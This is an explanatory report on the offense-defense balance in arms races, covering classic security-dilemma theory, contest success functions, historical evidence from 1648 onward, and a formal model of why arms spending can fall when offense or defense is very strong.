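# Offense-defense balance in arms races, and why defenders concede ground when offense is far stronger

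## What is the offense-defense balance in an arms race?

The offense-defense balance is a term from the study of war for how much easier it is to attack than to defend with the same resources. In Europe, it shifted back and forth as fortresses and siege weapons improved. Between the twelfth century and the late thirteenth, builders strengthened fortresses faster than attackers improved their means of destroying them, so sieges became harder. When firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century, the old walls could not withstand the bombardment, and attackers held the advantage until defenders won much of it back in the seventeenth century. This account comes from the historian John Nef, and the political scientist Robert Jervis quoted it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which became the classic article on the subject.

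The offense-defense balance is how much a given quantity of cannon achieves against a given quantity of wall. A king can buy more cannon, or his neighbor can build more walls, without changing the balance. Two sides are in an arms race when each keeps adding to its stock because the other does. The balance then determines how much one side must buy to make up for the other's purchases.

Most arms races stem from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whether or not Britain meant to. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defense has the advantage. When defense has a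 large advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbors only slightly less safe.

The security dilemma is usually explained by doubt about the other side's intentions, but one state's arms can threaten another even without that doubt. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) modeled two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Each arms partly to deter the other from attacking. But spending on deterrence makes the existing peace less attractive to the state that pays for it, which gives that state more reason to attack. This threatens the other state, which then has to arm more.

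### What a dollar of defense buys, and whether to strike first

Jervis used "the offense has the advantage" to mean that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He then separated two questions that the phrase tends to combine.

One is about budgets. If a rival spends a dollar on forces that could attack, must the defender spend more or less than a dollar to offset it? The answer is a cost-exchange ratio: what the defender must spend to cancel one extra unit of the attacker's spending. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, for instance, some analysts thought that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of defense. A missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about half a million, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. If it took fewer than 25 to stop a tank, defense was the better buy. (Later studies of the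 war cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a verdict.)

The other question is whether, with both sides' forces fixed, it is better to attack or to wait for the enemy to attack. Unprotected missiles and many kinds of bomber are easy to destroy before launch, so their owner has a reason to use them early in a crisis. Putting the same missiles in hardened silos removes that reason. A bomber that is easy to shoot down only after takeoff also creates no pressure to attack first.

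Jervis expected the budget question to matter most in arms races and the timing question to matter most in crises. The armies and navies of 1914 show the effect of timing. Generals on both sides believed that whoever moved first could push deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, so the armies rushed at each other. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in port, so each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself.

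The two answers often agree, since a state that gets more for its money from offense will usually also do better by attacking than by waiting. They can differ when nuclear weapons are involved. Offense seems to have the advantage against cities, because no state can defend them against a large nuclear attack. But if both sides have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, neither gains by going first. Jervis treated this outcome as equivalent to an advantage for defense, partly because a state can protect its retaliatory force for much less than a rival would spend trying to destroy it. The answer to the budget question therefore depends on whether the defender is trying to protect its cities or its missiles.

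### Ratios that run in opposite directions

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) defines the balance as the relative ease of conquest, which means taking and holding territory, not just winning an engagement. He proposed measuring it by either the probability that a determined aggressor could subjugate a target with comparable resources, or the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. He held that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he used "offense dominant" for periods when offense is easier than usual, even though an attacker may still face worse than even odds.

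Also in 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to overcome $1 billion of defending forces, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage.

Formal models often use the inverse ratio. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, uses a parameter m. In its main formula, m is the ratio of the defender's arms to the attacker's at which each side has an even chance of winning. In the example just given, even odds require one unit of defense for every three of attack, so m is 1/3.

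A "high ratio" therefore means strong defense in Glaser and Kaufmann, but strong offense in Bressler and colleagues. Van Evera's second measure also rises with the strength of defense, because an aggressor needs a larger resource advantage to overcome a stronger defense. From here on, "offense-defense ratio" means m. Higher values are better for the attacker, with values above 1 favoring offense and values below 1 favoring defense.

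### From arms to chances of winning

To say anything exact about an arms race one needs a rule that turns the two sides' arms into odds. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, who surveyed these functions, define them as giving each contestant's probability of winning as a function of the efforts that all of them make. The version that Bressler and colleagues used is

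attacker's chance = (m × attacker's arms) ÷ (m × attacker's arms + defender's arms)

and the defender's chance is whatever remains. The parameter m works as a multiplier on the attacker's arms: at m = 3, each attacking gun counts for as much as three defending guns. The odds are even when m times the attacker's arms equals the defender's arms, which is where the definition of m comes from. With equal arms on both sides the formula shrinks to m ÷ (m + 1).

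| m | Who has the advantage | Attacker's chance, equal arms | Attacker's chance, defender has twice the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Defense | 25% | 14% |
| 1 | Neither | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | Offense | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | Offense | 91% | 83% |

At m = 10, a defender needs ten times the attacker's arms to reach even odds. The last column shows that doubling its arms improves the defender's chance by 17 percentage points when m is 1, but by only about 8 when m is 10. This difference affects how much the two sides choose to spend.

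In this formula, the single number m determines the answers to both of Jervis's questions. On timing, a state has a better chance of winning if it attacks than if it is attacked exactly when m is above 1, whatever the size of the two forces. On budgets, a defender who starts at even odds must add m units of arms to cancel each unit the attacker adds. At other odds the number of units is different, because the odds stay the same only if the ratio between the two forces does. For example, if m is 3 and the defender wants a 90% chance of holding out, it needs 27 times the attacker's arms, and another 27 units for every unit the attacker adds after that. But a model with a single m cannot describe a case like the nuclear one, where the two questions have different answers.

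The formula also makes the effect of arms gradual, while strategists often think in thresholds. Van Evera observed that if attackers need a 3-to-1 advantage to conquer, a shift from a 2-to-1 lead to a 1-to-2 deficit means little, but that the same shift "means everything" if they need only 1.5 to 1. If "need" means the force required for even odds, the two cases are m = 1/3 and m = 2/3. The shift cuts the attacker's chance from 40% to 14% in the first case and from 57% to 25% in the second. The drop is larger when conquest is easier, as he argued, but the difference between the cases is much smaller than his wording suggests.

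Modelers can use other functions. This one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's formula for rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a privilege such as a monopoly. The odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so ten guns against five give the same odds as a thousand against five hundred. Hirshleifer pointed out that Tullock's formula belongs to one of two standard families. In the other, the odds depend on the difference between the efforts, so a lead of five guns is worth the same in a small battle as in a large one. He showed that the two families lead to significantly different results.

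The choice of formula matters most when one side has almost no arms. Under the ratio formula, a defender with no arms is certain to lose to an attacker with any, however strongly m favors defense. A defender concedes the contested ground when it accepts that loss and spends nothing to hold the ground.

### What belongs in the balance

Authors differ over what to include in the offense-defense balance. Keir Lieber argued for concentrating on technology. Bressler and colleagues include everything that affects an attacker's chance of success except the quantity of arms, and this report uses their broader definition. It covers technology, such as better siege weapons, and doctrine, which is how an army uses what it has. In 1940 the Germans put nearly all their armor into ten independent Panzer divisions, which could race ahead and encircle an enemy. The French placed more of their tanks in infantry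 units. A tank is less useful to an attacker when its formation moves at walking pace.

Geography usually helps the defender. Rivers, mountains and seas let only a few attackers across at a time, and expose them while they cross. Supply also matters. Napoleon's armies could move fast against Austria and Prussia because they could live off the farmland of central Europe. Russia was poorer and less densely farmed, so in 1812 they needed long supply columns, which slowed them down.

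Morale is harder to classify as favoring offense or defense, because the same act can do either. The Mongols threatened to massacre anyone who resisted, and some opponents surrendered without a fight, which gave the Mongols a very large offensive advantage. But when Hulagu Khan sent such a threat to the Mamluk Sultanate in 1260, its sultan told his soldiers that the only alternative to victory was a horrible death, and they destroyed the Mongol force at Ain Jalut.

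Van Evera added diplomacy to the list, since a state with defensive allies is harder to conquer. Bressler and colleagues leave out other states' reactions because their model has only two states.

The offense-defense balance is therefore specific to each pair of opponents, and statements about the balance of an era are averages at best. For centuries, it favored offense more between France and Germany than between Britain and France, because of the English Channel. It may also depend on which side attacks. Given the two countries' tank doctrines in 1940, a German attack on France probably had better prospects than a French attack on Germany with the same forces. Bressler and colleagues assume the same m for both sides to keep the mathematics manageable. They define the attacker as the side that strikes first in a war, which need not be the side that declares it. Prussia declared war on France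 in 1806, but Napoleon invaded Prussia, so France counts as the attacker.

The territory at stake can also be ocean. Between the world wars, the United States and Japan bargained over the western Pacific, and Jervis describes the naval treaties of the period as an attempt to help both sides' defenses at once. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The limit on ships restricted arms, but the ban on fortifications also changed the offense-defense balance, because an American fleet crossing the ocean to attack Japan would have no protected bases on the way. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense."

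Jia and colleagues note that contest success functions are used to study tournaments, sports and lobbying as well as war. The prize may be a market that one firm holds and another wants, or a computer system that an intruder tries to enter and its owner defends. In the computer case, the arms are the money and skilled labor that each side puts in, and m reflects factors such as how hard it is to find a flaw in the software compared with fixing it.

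## Why was offensive advantage expected to speed up arms races, and does the evidence agree?

Most security scholars expected two rivals to arm faster as m rose. Jervis explained why in 1978, and twenty years later Van Evera expanded the reasoning into seven incentives to build larger forces. Both considered what a frightened but sensible government would do next, without writing equations.

### The classical argument

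Offensive advantage was expected to speed up arms races because each state would have to answer its rival's purchase with a larger one, so the exchange would keep growing. If defense has the advantage and one state adds to its arms, its neighbor becomes only slightly less safe and can make up the loss with a smaller addition. The first state then needs a still smaller one, and the exchange dies out.

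If attackers can win quickly, a state also cannot wait for clear evidence that its rival is building new weapons. Jervis thought this was true even of rich states with large industries, because the war would end before their factories' output reached the army. So states keep more soldiers under arms in peacetime. In 1913, the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army, saying that reservists would take three to four weeks to mobilize, and by then "the affair will already have been settled."

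Van Evera added reasons to expect faster arms races that have less to do with the battlefield. When conquest is easy, a state can use one captured province to take the next, so the forces that win or hold a province are worth more. Governments also guard military secrets more closely. Their rivals have to guess, and they plan for the worst because they would rather waste money than risk a fatal shortfall. Arms control agreements become rarer too, since a small violation could give the cheater a dangerous lead. Each side therefore wants stricter inspection while the other is hiding more.

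Offensive advantage also makes it harder to judge a state's intentions from its weapons. Where defense works well, a state that only wants to keep what it has can buy forts and fixed guns, so buying armored divisions suggests aggressive intent. As offense gains, forts become poor value and peaceful states buy armored divisions too. The quantity of arms also becomes harder to interpret. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could any longer attack Germany successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was assuming that some amount of arms is enough for defense, but if m is very high, it is hard to say what that amount would be.

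Charles Glaser pointed out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this last step has a gap, because Jervis does not really explain how rational states get into a spiral of growing hostility. A state that cannot infer its rival's motives from the rival's weapons has learned nothing new, so it should keep the opinion it already held rather than assume the worst. Glaser cited a game-theoretic answer by Andrew Kydd. If the rival thinks the state may already know it is in no danger, the state's further arming looks like greed, and the rival's suspicion is reasonable even when it is wrong.

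### When offensive and defensive arms look different

Jervis based his predictions about arms races on both the offense-defense balance and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones, because so much depends on what states can learn from each other's weapons. Combining the two factors gave him four cases.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look the same** | Arms races are likely, and crises tend to turn into war. Europe before 1914 came close. | States threaten each other somewhat, but peaceful ones can usually all be secure. Jervis thought most of history was like this. |
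| **Arms look different** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming each other and get warning of an attack, but aggression may succeed. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

Offensive advantage reliably produces a race only in the top left cell. In the bottom left, peaceful states can buy defensive arms and respond only to neighbors who buy offensive ones. But if offense is far enough ahead, defensive arms cost too much and even peaceful states buy offensive ones, which puts them in the same position as states in the top left.

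Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent a lot of time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could see that some weapons clearly belonged to one kind, even without a precise dividing line. Both had a point. A fort cannot cross a border, and Russia's broad railway gauge hindered any army that tried to run its trains across the frontier, including Russia's own. But anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the missiles that covered the battlefield.

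Some scholars doubt that a visible difference would help much. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes a split among realists, who explain world politics by the absence of any authority above states. Defensive realists think a state can infer its rival's intentions from the forces the rival chooses. Offensive realists think such inferences are bound to fail, because an aggressor has good reason to hide its aims.

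### The spiral in numbers

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson was the first to turn arms races into equations, with each side's arming driven by the other's. Jervis remarked that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. The rule below is an illustration in the same spirit and simpler than Richardson's own equations. Each state wants

arms = g + m × rival's arms

where g is a baseline that it would hold even if the rival had nothing. The second term is what the state needs for even odds if the rival attacks.

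Suppose both states start at the baseline g, and each adds half a unit of arms above it for every unit the other has, so m is 0.5. Each first raises its arms to 1.5g, then to 1.75g and 1.875g, in shrinking steps toward 2g. Whenever m is below 1, arms level off where x = g + mx, which gives x = g ÷ (1 − m). That level is 1.25g when m is 0.2, 2g when it is 0.5 and 10g when it is 0.9. When m is 1 or more, arms never level off. At exactly 1, each state adds another g every round. At 1.5, both go from g to 2.5g, 4.75g and 8.125g, and each step is larger than the last.

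The rule also implies that a new threat to one state can lead its existing rival to arm. Suppose a state acquires a new enemy elsewhere and raises its baseline by one unit. If m is 0.5, it ends up with 1.33 more units than before, and its original rival with 0.67 more. If m is 0.9, the figures are 5.3 and 4.7, so the rival's increase is almost as large as the first state's.

The odds depend only on the ratio between the two states' arms, so two states with 10g each are exactly as safe as they were with g each, and much poorer. Glaser raised a related objection to Jervis, who argued that a state's buildup can leave it less secure once the other side has replied. Glaser said this explains only why the state is less secure than it was just after its own buildup, not why it should be less secure than before the race began. The spiral alone explains why a race is wasteful, but explaining why it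 is dangerous requires an additional factor, such as the growing suspicion in Kydd's account.

A larger defect of the rule is that it ignores whether more arms are worth their cost. At m = 10, a state following the rule buys ten guns for each of its rival's, whatever the guns cost and however little the contested ground is worth. When governments weigh the cost, spending can peak near parity between offense and defense, and Bressler and colleagues reject the view that more offensive advantage always leaves states worse off.

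### Van Evera's three cases

Most of the evidence is about wars, which are easier to count than arms races. Van Evera examined Europe and the United States since 1789, and China from 722 to 221 BCE. For each era in Europe, he judged whether military and diplomatic conditions together favored aggressors or defenders, and which side the leaders believed had the advantage.

| Era | The balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | War among great powers |
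|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The rises and falls match leaders' beliefs very closely but fail to match reality in one period, 1890–1918, so Van Evera concluded that belief has the stronger effect. He considered this a fairly strong test because he knew of no other theory that explained the same pattern.

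But the scores are Van Evera's own estimates, and they include diplomacy. He counts Britain's readiness to join the weaker side in a European war as an advantage for defense. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, had already objected to an earlier version of this history, arguing that nearly all of the fit came from two diplomatic facts, Britain's conduct up to 1870 and Bismarck's alliances afterward. Saying that defensive diplomacy causes peace is close to saying that there is less war when states try to avoid it. The published scores support Fearon for at least one era, 1856–71, for which Van Evera rated purely military conditions as mixed and diplomacy tipped the total toward aggressors.

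In China, infantry replaced chariots, rulers introduced conscription, and the largest armies grew to more than a million men. Before about 550 BCE, defenders often won. Tsin and Ch'i fought three great battles between 632 and 567, and the defender won each time. At the end of the period, Ch'in conquered all of China in nine years. Warfare became almost constant and far more brutal as offense grew stronger. Van Evera rated this test as weak because historians know too little about ancient Chinese politics to rule out other causes. The test is also partly circular, because he measured the growing power of offense by the fall in the number of independent states, from two hundred to seven to one, and conquest on that scale involves a great deal of war whatever its cause.

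The American case is based on geography. The United States has had oceans on two sides and no strong neighbors, and has fought other great powers three times, in 1812, 1917 and 1941. By Van Evera's count, Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five such wars over the same two centuries. He conceded that democracy might explain the difference, or that states without shared borders may have less to fight about.

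None of this directly tests the claim about arms races. Van Evera lists ten ways in which offense leads to war, but he could score only two of them for the whole European period, and both were kinds of expansion. He had only scattered evidence on arms races, such as the competition between European armies in 1912–14. The Cold War fits the claim badly, because his table shows the balance favoring defenders both in fact and in belief, yet he also writes that the United States raced "energetically" with the Soviet Union. He explains that both governments were slow to see how much nuclear weapons had helped defenders.

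### The peaceful nineteenth century

In his own study, Fearon started from an earlier date, 1648, and found evidence for the opposite. To avoid arguing over individual weapons, he judged the balance by how wars went. He took long wars full of sieges as a sign that defense had the advantage, and short wars decided by a few battles as a sign that offense did.

By this standard, 1648–1789 was an age of defense. Armies spent whole campaigns besieging fortresses, and Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could expect from repeated successes was a small frontier city or some land that would not repay the cost. Then Napoleon showed how powerful a mass army could be, and later armies moved by rail. Wars in 1815–1913 were short and decisive. Fearon compared the two periods using the political scientist Jack Levy's data on the great powers.

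| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars between great powers | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars (great powers only) | 152,070 | 38,620 |

The difference in length follows from the method, since the first period is classed as defensive because its wars were long. Great powers also fought each other less than a third as often in the age of offense. This difference does not follow from the method, and it is the opposite of the prediction.

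His explanation is that a strong offense makes war a bigger gamble. He gave the example of a ruler who values a share x of the region's territory at √x, so each additional province is worth less than the one before. If war ends in total victory or total defeat with equal chances, it is worth 0.5 to this ruler, the same as keeping a quarter of the region in peace. If defense improves so that a stalemate at half the territory becomes a third, equally likely outcome, war is worth 0.57, the same as a peaceful share of 32%. Two such rulers would both prefer peace to war at any division between 25–75 and 75–25 in the first case, but only between 32–68 and 68–32 in the second. He conjectured that a narrower range makes bargaining more likely to fail, in which case stronger defense would bring more war.

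The fate of rulers who lost wars fits this. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no major power's monarch lost the throne because of a war. After Napoleon, defeat often brought occupation or revolution. Fearon cited a study of 1815–1975 by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller, which found that 18.8% of regimes that went to war fell violently during the war or within three years. Of the regimes that started a war and lost it, 44% fell this way. Major powers also seem to have become more selective about starting wars. They won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, and 73.6% of those they started in the nineteenth century.

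Van Evera, who knew this argument from an earlier draft, accepted its logic but replied that very few leaders in the historical record gave the strength of offense as a reason for caution. That is a fair reply, though rulers may be cautious without explaining why. More seriously, the comparison covers only two periods, with four great-power wars in the second, and much else changed between them. Fearon himself attributed part of the difference to a new idea of legitimacy, under which monarchs had to justify a war's results to their people. His measure also counts anything that makes stalemates rarer as a gain for offense, even if it helps defenders just as much. His numbers are good evidence against the simple prediction, but much weaker evidence for his own explanation.

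He also reported two facts that support the classical view. Nuclear weapons made it almost impossible to conquer a major power, and the major powers have not fought each other since. Of the 67 wars between states from 1815 onward in the data he used, 59 were between neighbors or countries less than 150 miles apart by water. This is what one would expect if distance helps defenders, though neighbors also have more to quarrel about.

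Scholars disagree even about whether being a secure island made Britain more peaceful. Van Evera pointed out that Britain joined several European wars but started none by itself. Fearon counted all wars since 1815 and found that Britain had fought in 19, level with Russia and behind only France. Germany, with the most exposed borders of any major power in Europe, had fought in fewer than half as many. He thought the Channel had let Britain fight safe wars far from home.

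### A statistical test, and the trouble with measurement

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney ran the broadest test in *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005). They used statistical models of the number of wars and the number of lesser military disputes that broke out across the international system over time. They tested whether shifts in the offense-defense balance have an important effect on conflict, and whether the balance explains conflict better than rival theories do. Their results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, while other theories had important explanatory power.

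This kind of test needs a single score for the whole system at any one time. If the balance is specific to each pair of states, that score averages cases as different as the English Channel and the plains of Poland, and the test may show no effect even if the balance matters a great deal for each pair. The result is therefore strongest as evidence against explanations of whole eras, such as Van Evera's. All three studies measured conflict, and none systematically measured how fast states armed, so the prediction about arms races is still close to untested.

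Some critics doubt that anyone can measure the balance. Keir Lieber objected that sorting weapons into offensive and defensive is subjective. Richard Betts and others complained that the broad definition covers so much that it becomes a "gross megavariable." Fearon pointed out that in the nineteenth century, better transport let armies move faster while breech-loading rifles gave them more firepower, and there is no agreed way to add the two together. Judgments of the same weapon can also conflict. Writers often say that tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, but they describe the tank-filled front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact as favoring defense.

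Fearon thought the tank puzzle came from confusing Germany's advantage with an advantage for offense. Germany became stronger by learning to use tanks before its rivals did, but tanks might still have favored defense if every army had used them well. Under the broad definition used here, Germany's lead counts as part of the balance, but only when Germany is the attacker.

To use Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, analysts estimate what forces an attacker would need against a given opponent, as military planners already do. They don't have to classify weapons. This is probably the best available method, but as Fearon noted, it gives no balance for the system as a whole, so the theory can no longer explain why some centuries have more war than others.

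### Wrong about the balance, in both directions

Governments also have to make these estimates, and they arm according to what they believe. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and in the following decades most observers assumed the next war would be the same. Every European power adopted an offensive war plan. Van Evera calls this belief the "cult of the offensive" and says it peaked in the years before 1914.

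In reality, machine guns, accurate rifles, barbed wire and trenches gave the defender a large advantage wherever an attack came. Railways then let the defender bring up reinforcements faster than the invader could, because a retreating army tore up the track it left and could still use the lines behind it. Jervis thought that if leaders had understood the technology of their time, Europe would have been in the safest of his four cases, and even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure. Instead, states kept their defense budgets high and responded sharply to increases on the other side.

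For example, under the rule used earlier, if m is really 0.2 but both governments believe it is 0.9, each ends up with 10g of arms instead of 1.25g, eight times as much. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) distinguishes buildups that suit a state's circumstances from those that do not. If a state's situation requires more arms, arming is its best policy even at the risk of provoking a war. Unsuitable buildups reduce the state's security and make war needlessly likely. The offensive buildup before 1914 seems to have been unsuitable in this sense.

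Fearon questioned how much 1914 proves, because scholars drew much of the theory from this one war and then used the same war as its main test. He also asked why, if belief in offense is so dangerous, Europe's great powers stayed at peace with each other for 24 years after 1890, while that belief was at its height. He answered that leaders who expected quick victories also knew that the loser might lose everything.

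After 1918, Britain and France made the opposite error. They had learned in the trenches that defense had the advantage, and they expected this to remain true. Jervis credits this belief with helping peaceful states avoid arms races between the wars, as the classical argument predicts. But by the late 1930s Germany had found a way to attack with armor, and few people outside Germany noticed. Confidence in defense had kept the arms race slow, but it also made German expansion seem less alarming than it was. During the Munich crisis of 1938, Britain had only two divisions available to send to the continent.

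## Why can arms spending fall when either side has a very large advantage?

Arms are worth buying only if they change who wins. If attack and defense are evenly matched, a few more guns can decide a war, so each side has reason to buy many. But a few more guns change the odds very little when either attack or defense has a very large advantage, so both sides can spend less. Bressler and colleagues formalized this reasoning in a 2021 model and kept the conclusion in their 2024 revision.

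In this model, a state stops buying arms when the next gun costs more than it is worth. Under the rule used earlier to illustrate the spiral, each state instead bought enough arms for even odds, whatever the price.

### Two states that count the cost

In 2018, Fearon published a model of when two states can arm enough to keep the peace. Bressler and colleagues extended it to include what the states spend when peace fails.

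The two states are identical, and each has an income of 1 in every period. Both decide at the same time how much of that income to spend on arms, see what the other has bought, and then choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, they divide the issues in dispute equally and face the same choices in the next period, when they have to pay for arms again. After a war, the winner rules both territories for good and never needs arms again, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

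Suppose the disputed issues are worth 0.4 per period, and the other state's land would be worth 0.5 per period to a conqueror. A war costs the winner 0.1 per period (the model spreads the cost over all later periods, for convenience). The discount factor is 0.5, which means that each state values a gain in the next period half as much as the same gain now. The stakes φ, the value of winning compared with losing, are then

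φ = (issues − war cost + discount factor × (own income + conquered land)) ÷ (1 − discount factor)

= (0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2.1

So winning is worth 2.1 periods of income. Nearly half of that is the state's own future income, which counts because a defeated state loses it.

### Four situations

Bressler and colleagues began with a simpler case, in which both states have the same fixed amount of arms and decide only whether to attack. The outcome depends on whether m is above 1 and whether attacking a peaceful neighbor is better than leaving it alone.

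| | Attacking a peaceful neighbor pays | Peace pays better |
|---|---|---|
| Offense has the advantage | Offensive war: each state attacks, whatever the other does. | Security dilemma: each state attacks only if it expects the other to. |
| Defense has the advantage | Rope-a-dope: one state attacks, and the other prefers to wait for it. | Stable deterrence: neither state attacks. |

August 1914 is an example of offensive war. Germany attacked through Belgium on the 5th and France attacked in Alsace-Lorraine on the 7th because both wrongly believed that offense had the advantage.

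In the security dilemma, peace and mutual attack are both possible outcomes. Each state knows that the other would prefer peace, but if it expects an attack anyway, it does better to attack too. Bressler and colleagues assume that the states settle on peace, which is better for both. This assumption is optimistic, since the security dilemma is usually thought to make states fear being attacked.

"Rope-a-dope" was Muhammad Ali's tactic against George Foreman in 1974, when Ali leaned on the ropes and let Foreman tire himself out punching before hitting back. A state in this position wants the war but would rather be the defender. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, planned the battle of Verdun in 1916 this way. His troops would take the high ground near the city so that the French would counterattack into German artillery. He expected to put five French soldiers out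 of action for every two Germans. But many German units advanced past their objectives into weaker positions, and after almost a year of fighting the two armies had suffered similar losses, more than 700,000 men in all.

### When even certain victory costs too much

If war is expensive enough, a state prefers peace even to an attack that is certain to succeed. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. To find the threshold, suppose that the neighbor has no arms at all, so the attacker can win while spending almost nothing. Victory brings the other half of the disputed issues at once and the conquered land from the next period on. Attacking is therefore never worthwhile if

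war cost > half the issues + discount factor × conquered land

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The cost of war is only 0.1, so a state would attack if it were certain to win. If the cost were 0.5, neither state would attack, however high m was, and neither would need arms.

Bressler and colleagues think this condition may now hold for much of the world, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and many others are under the protection of one that does. If so, new cyberweapons or AI-enabled weapons could give offense a larger advantage without making an attack worthwhile. This holds only if both sides have second-strike capability and each believes the other would use it. A state that could destroy all its rival's missiles first, or shoot them down in flight, would escape most of the retaliation. The condition also does not cover a war that starts by accident.

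### What it takes to keep the peace

When war is affordable, each state needs enough arms to make its rival's best attack worth no more than peace. The rival can buy extra arms and attack in the same period, before the other state has time to respond. If each state has a in arms and the best amount for an attacker is b, peace can hold when

(1 − a + half the issues) ÷ (1 − discount factor) ≥ 1 − b + φ × attacker's chance of winning

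At m = 1, each state in the example has to spend 23% of its income on arms. Peace is worth (1 − 0.233 + 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 1.93 to each state. A rival's best attack would use 47% of its income, twice what the defender spends, and would succeed two times in three. That attack is worth 1 − 0.467 + 2.1 × 0.667, which is also 1.93, so the states are just willing to stay at peace.

Keeping the peace takes far less spending when defense has the advantage. At m = 0.5 each state needs to spend only 5%, and at m = 0.1 only 0.7%. Above m = 1 no amount of spending is enough to keep the peace. More arms would make an attack less likely to succeed, but they would also reduce the income left to enjoy in peacetime by too much.

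With these numbers, peace happens to fail exactly where offense gains the advantage. If war cost 0.3 instead of 0.1, peace could last until m reached about 2.3, where each state would spend 12% of its income on arms.

Nazi Germany's rearmament shows how an arms buildup can make peace more costly. Military spending rose from 1% of national product in 1933 to 20% in 1938, and many German cities were rationing butter and meat by 1935. Friedrich Fromm, who ran the army's central administrative office, warned that completing the program without a war would leave a huge arms industry with too few orders and cause an economic contraction. Bressler and colleagues take this example from the historian Adam Tooze, who concluded that war had become the logical consequence of the preparations. But Hitler wanted conquest from the start and was not arming to deter anyone, so the case is better evidence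 that a heavily armed peace is costly than that the cost leads to war.

Toyotomi Hideyoshi faced a similar problem after he unified Japan in 1590. He had an army of about 250,000 men and no one left to fight at home, and he had won over many warlords by promising them riches from new conquests. He invaded Korea in 1592.

### What each side spends in a war

Once peace fails, both states buy arms to improve their chances in the war. Let A be the attacker's arms and D the defender's. The attacker's chance of winning is mA ÷ (mA + D). A small extra purchase by the attacker raises that chance at a rate of mD ÷ (mA + D)² per unit, and the same purchase by the defender lowers it at a rate of mA ÷ (mA + D)². Since a unit of arms costs one unit of income and victory is worth φ, each side keeps buying until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

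attacker: φ × mD ÷ (mA + D)² = 1

defender: φ × mA ÷ (mA + D)² = 1

The two conditions can both be true only if A = D. Replacing D with A in the first one gives φ × m ÷ (A(1 + m)²) = 1, so

each side's spending = mφ ÷ (1 + m)²

When both sides attack at once in the model, each is equally likely to end up as the attacker, and the formula is the same.

With equal arms, the attacker's chance of winning is m ÷ (1 + m) and the defender's is 1 ÷ (1 + m). Each side's spending equals the stakes, φ, multiplied by both chances. At m = 1, spending is φ × ½ × ½, or a quarter of the stakes, which is its maximum. At m = 3, it falls to φ × ¾ × ¼, or three-sixteenths of the stakes. Changing m to 1/m only swaps the two chances, so spending is the same when offense has a threefold advantage as when defense does.

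Arms spending can fall because an extra gun changes the odds of winning very little when either side has a very large advantage. Suppose each side has 100 guns. At m = 1, a 101st gun raises the attacker's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. At m = 10, the attacker already wins 91% of the time, and the extra gun adds only 0.08 points. At m = 100, it adds 0.01. An extra gun helps the defender equally little, because any increase in the defender's chance of winning is an equal decrease in the attacker's.

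| m | Outcome in the example | Each side's arms spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 0.7% of income, every period |
| 0.5 | Peace | 5%, every period |
| 1 | Peace | 23%, every period |
| 1.5 | War | 50%, once |
| 3 | War | 39%, once |
| 10 | War | 17%, once |
| 100 | War | 2%, once |

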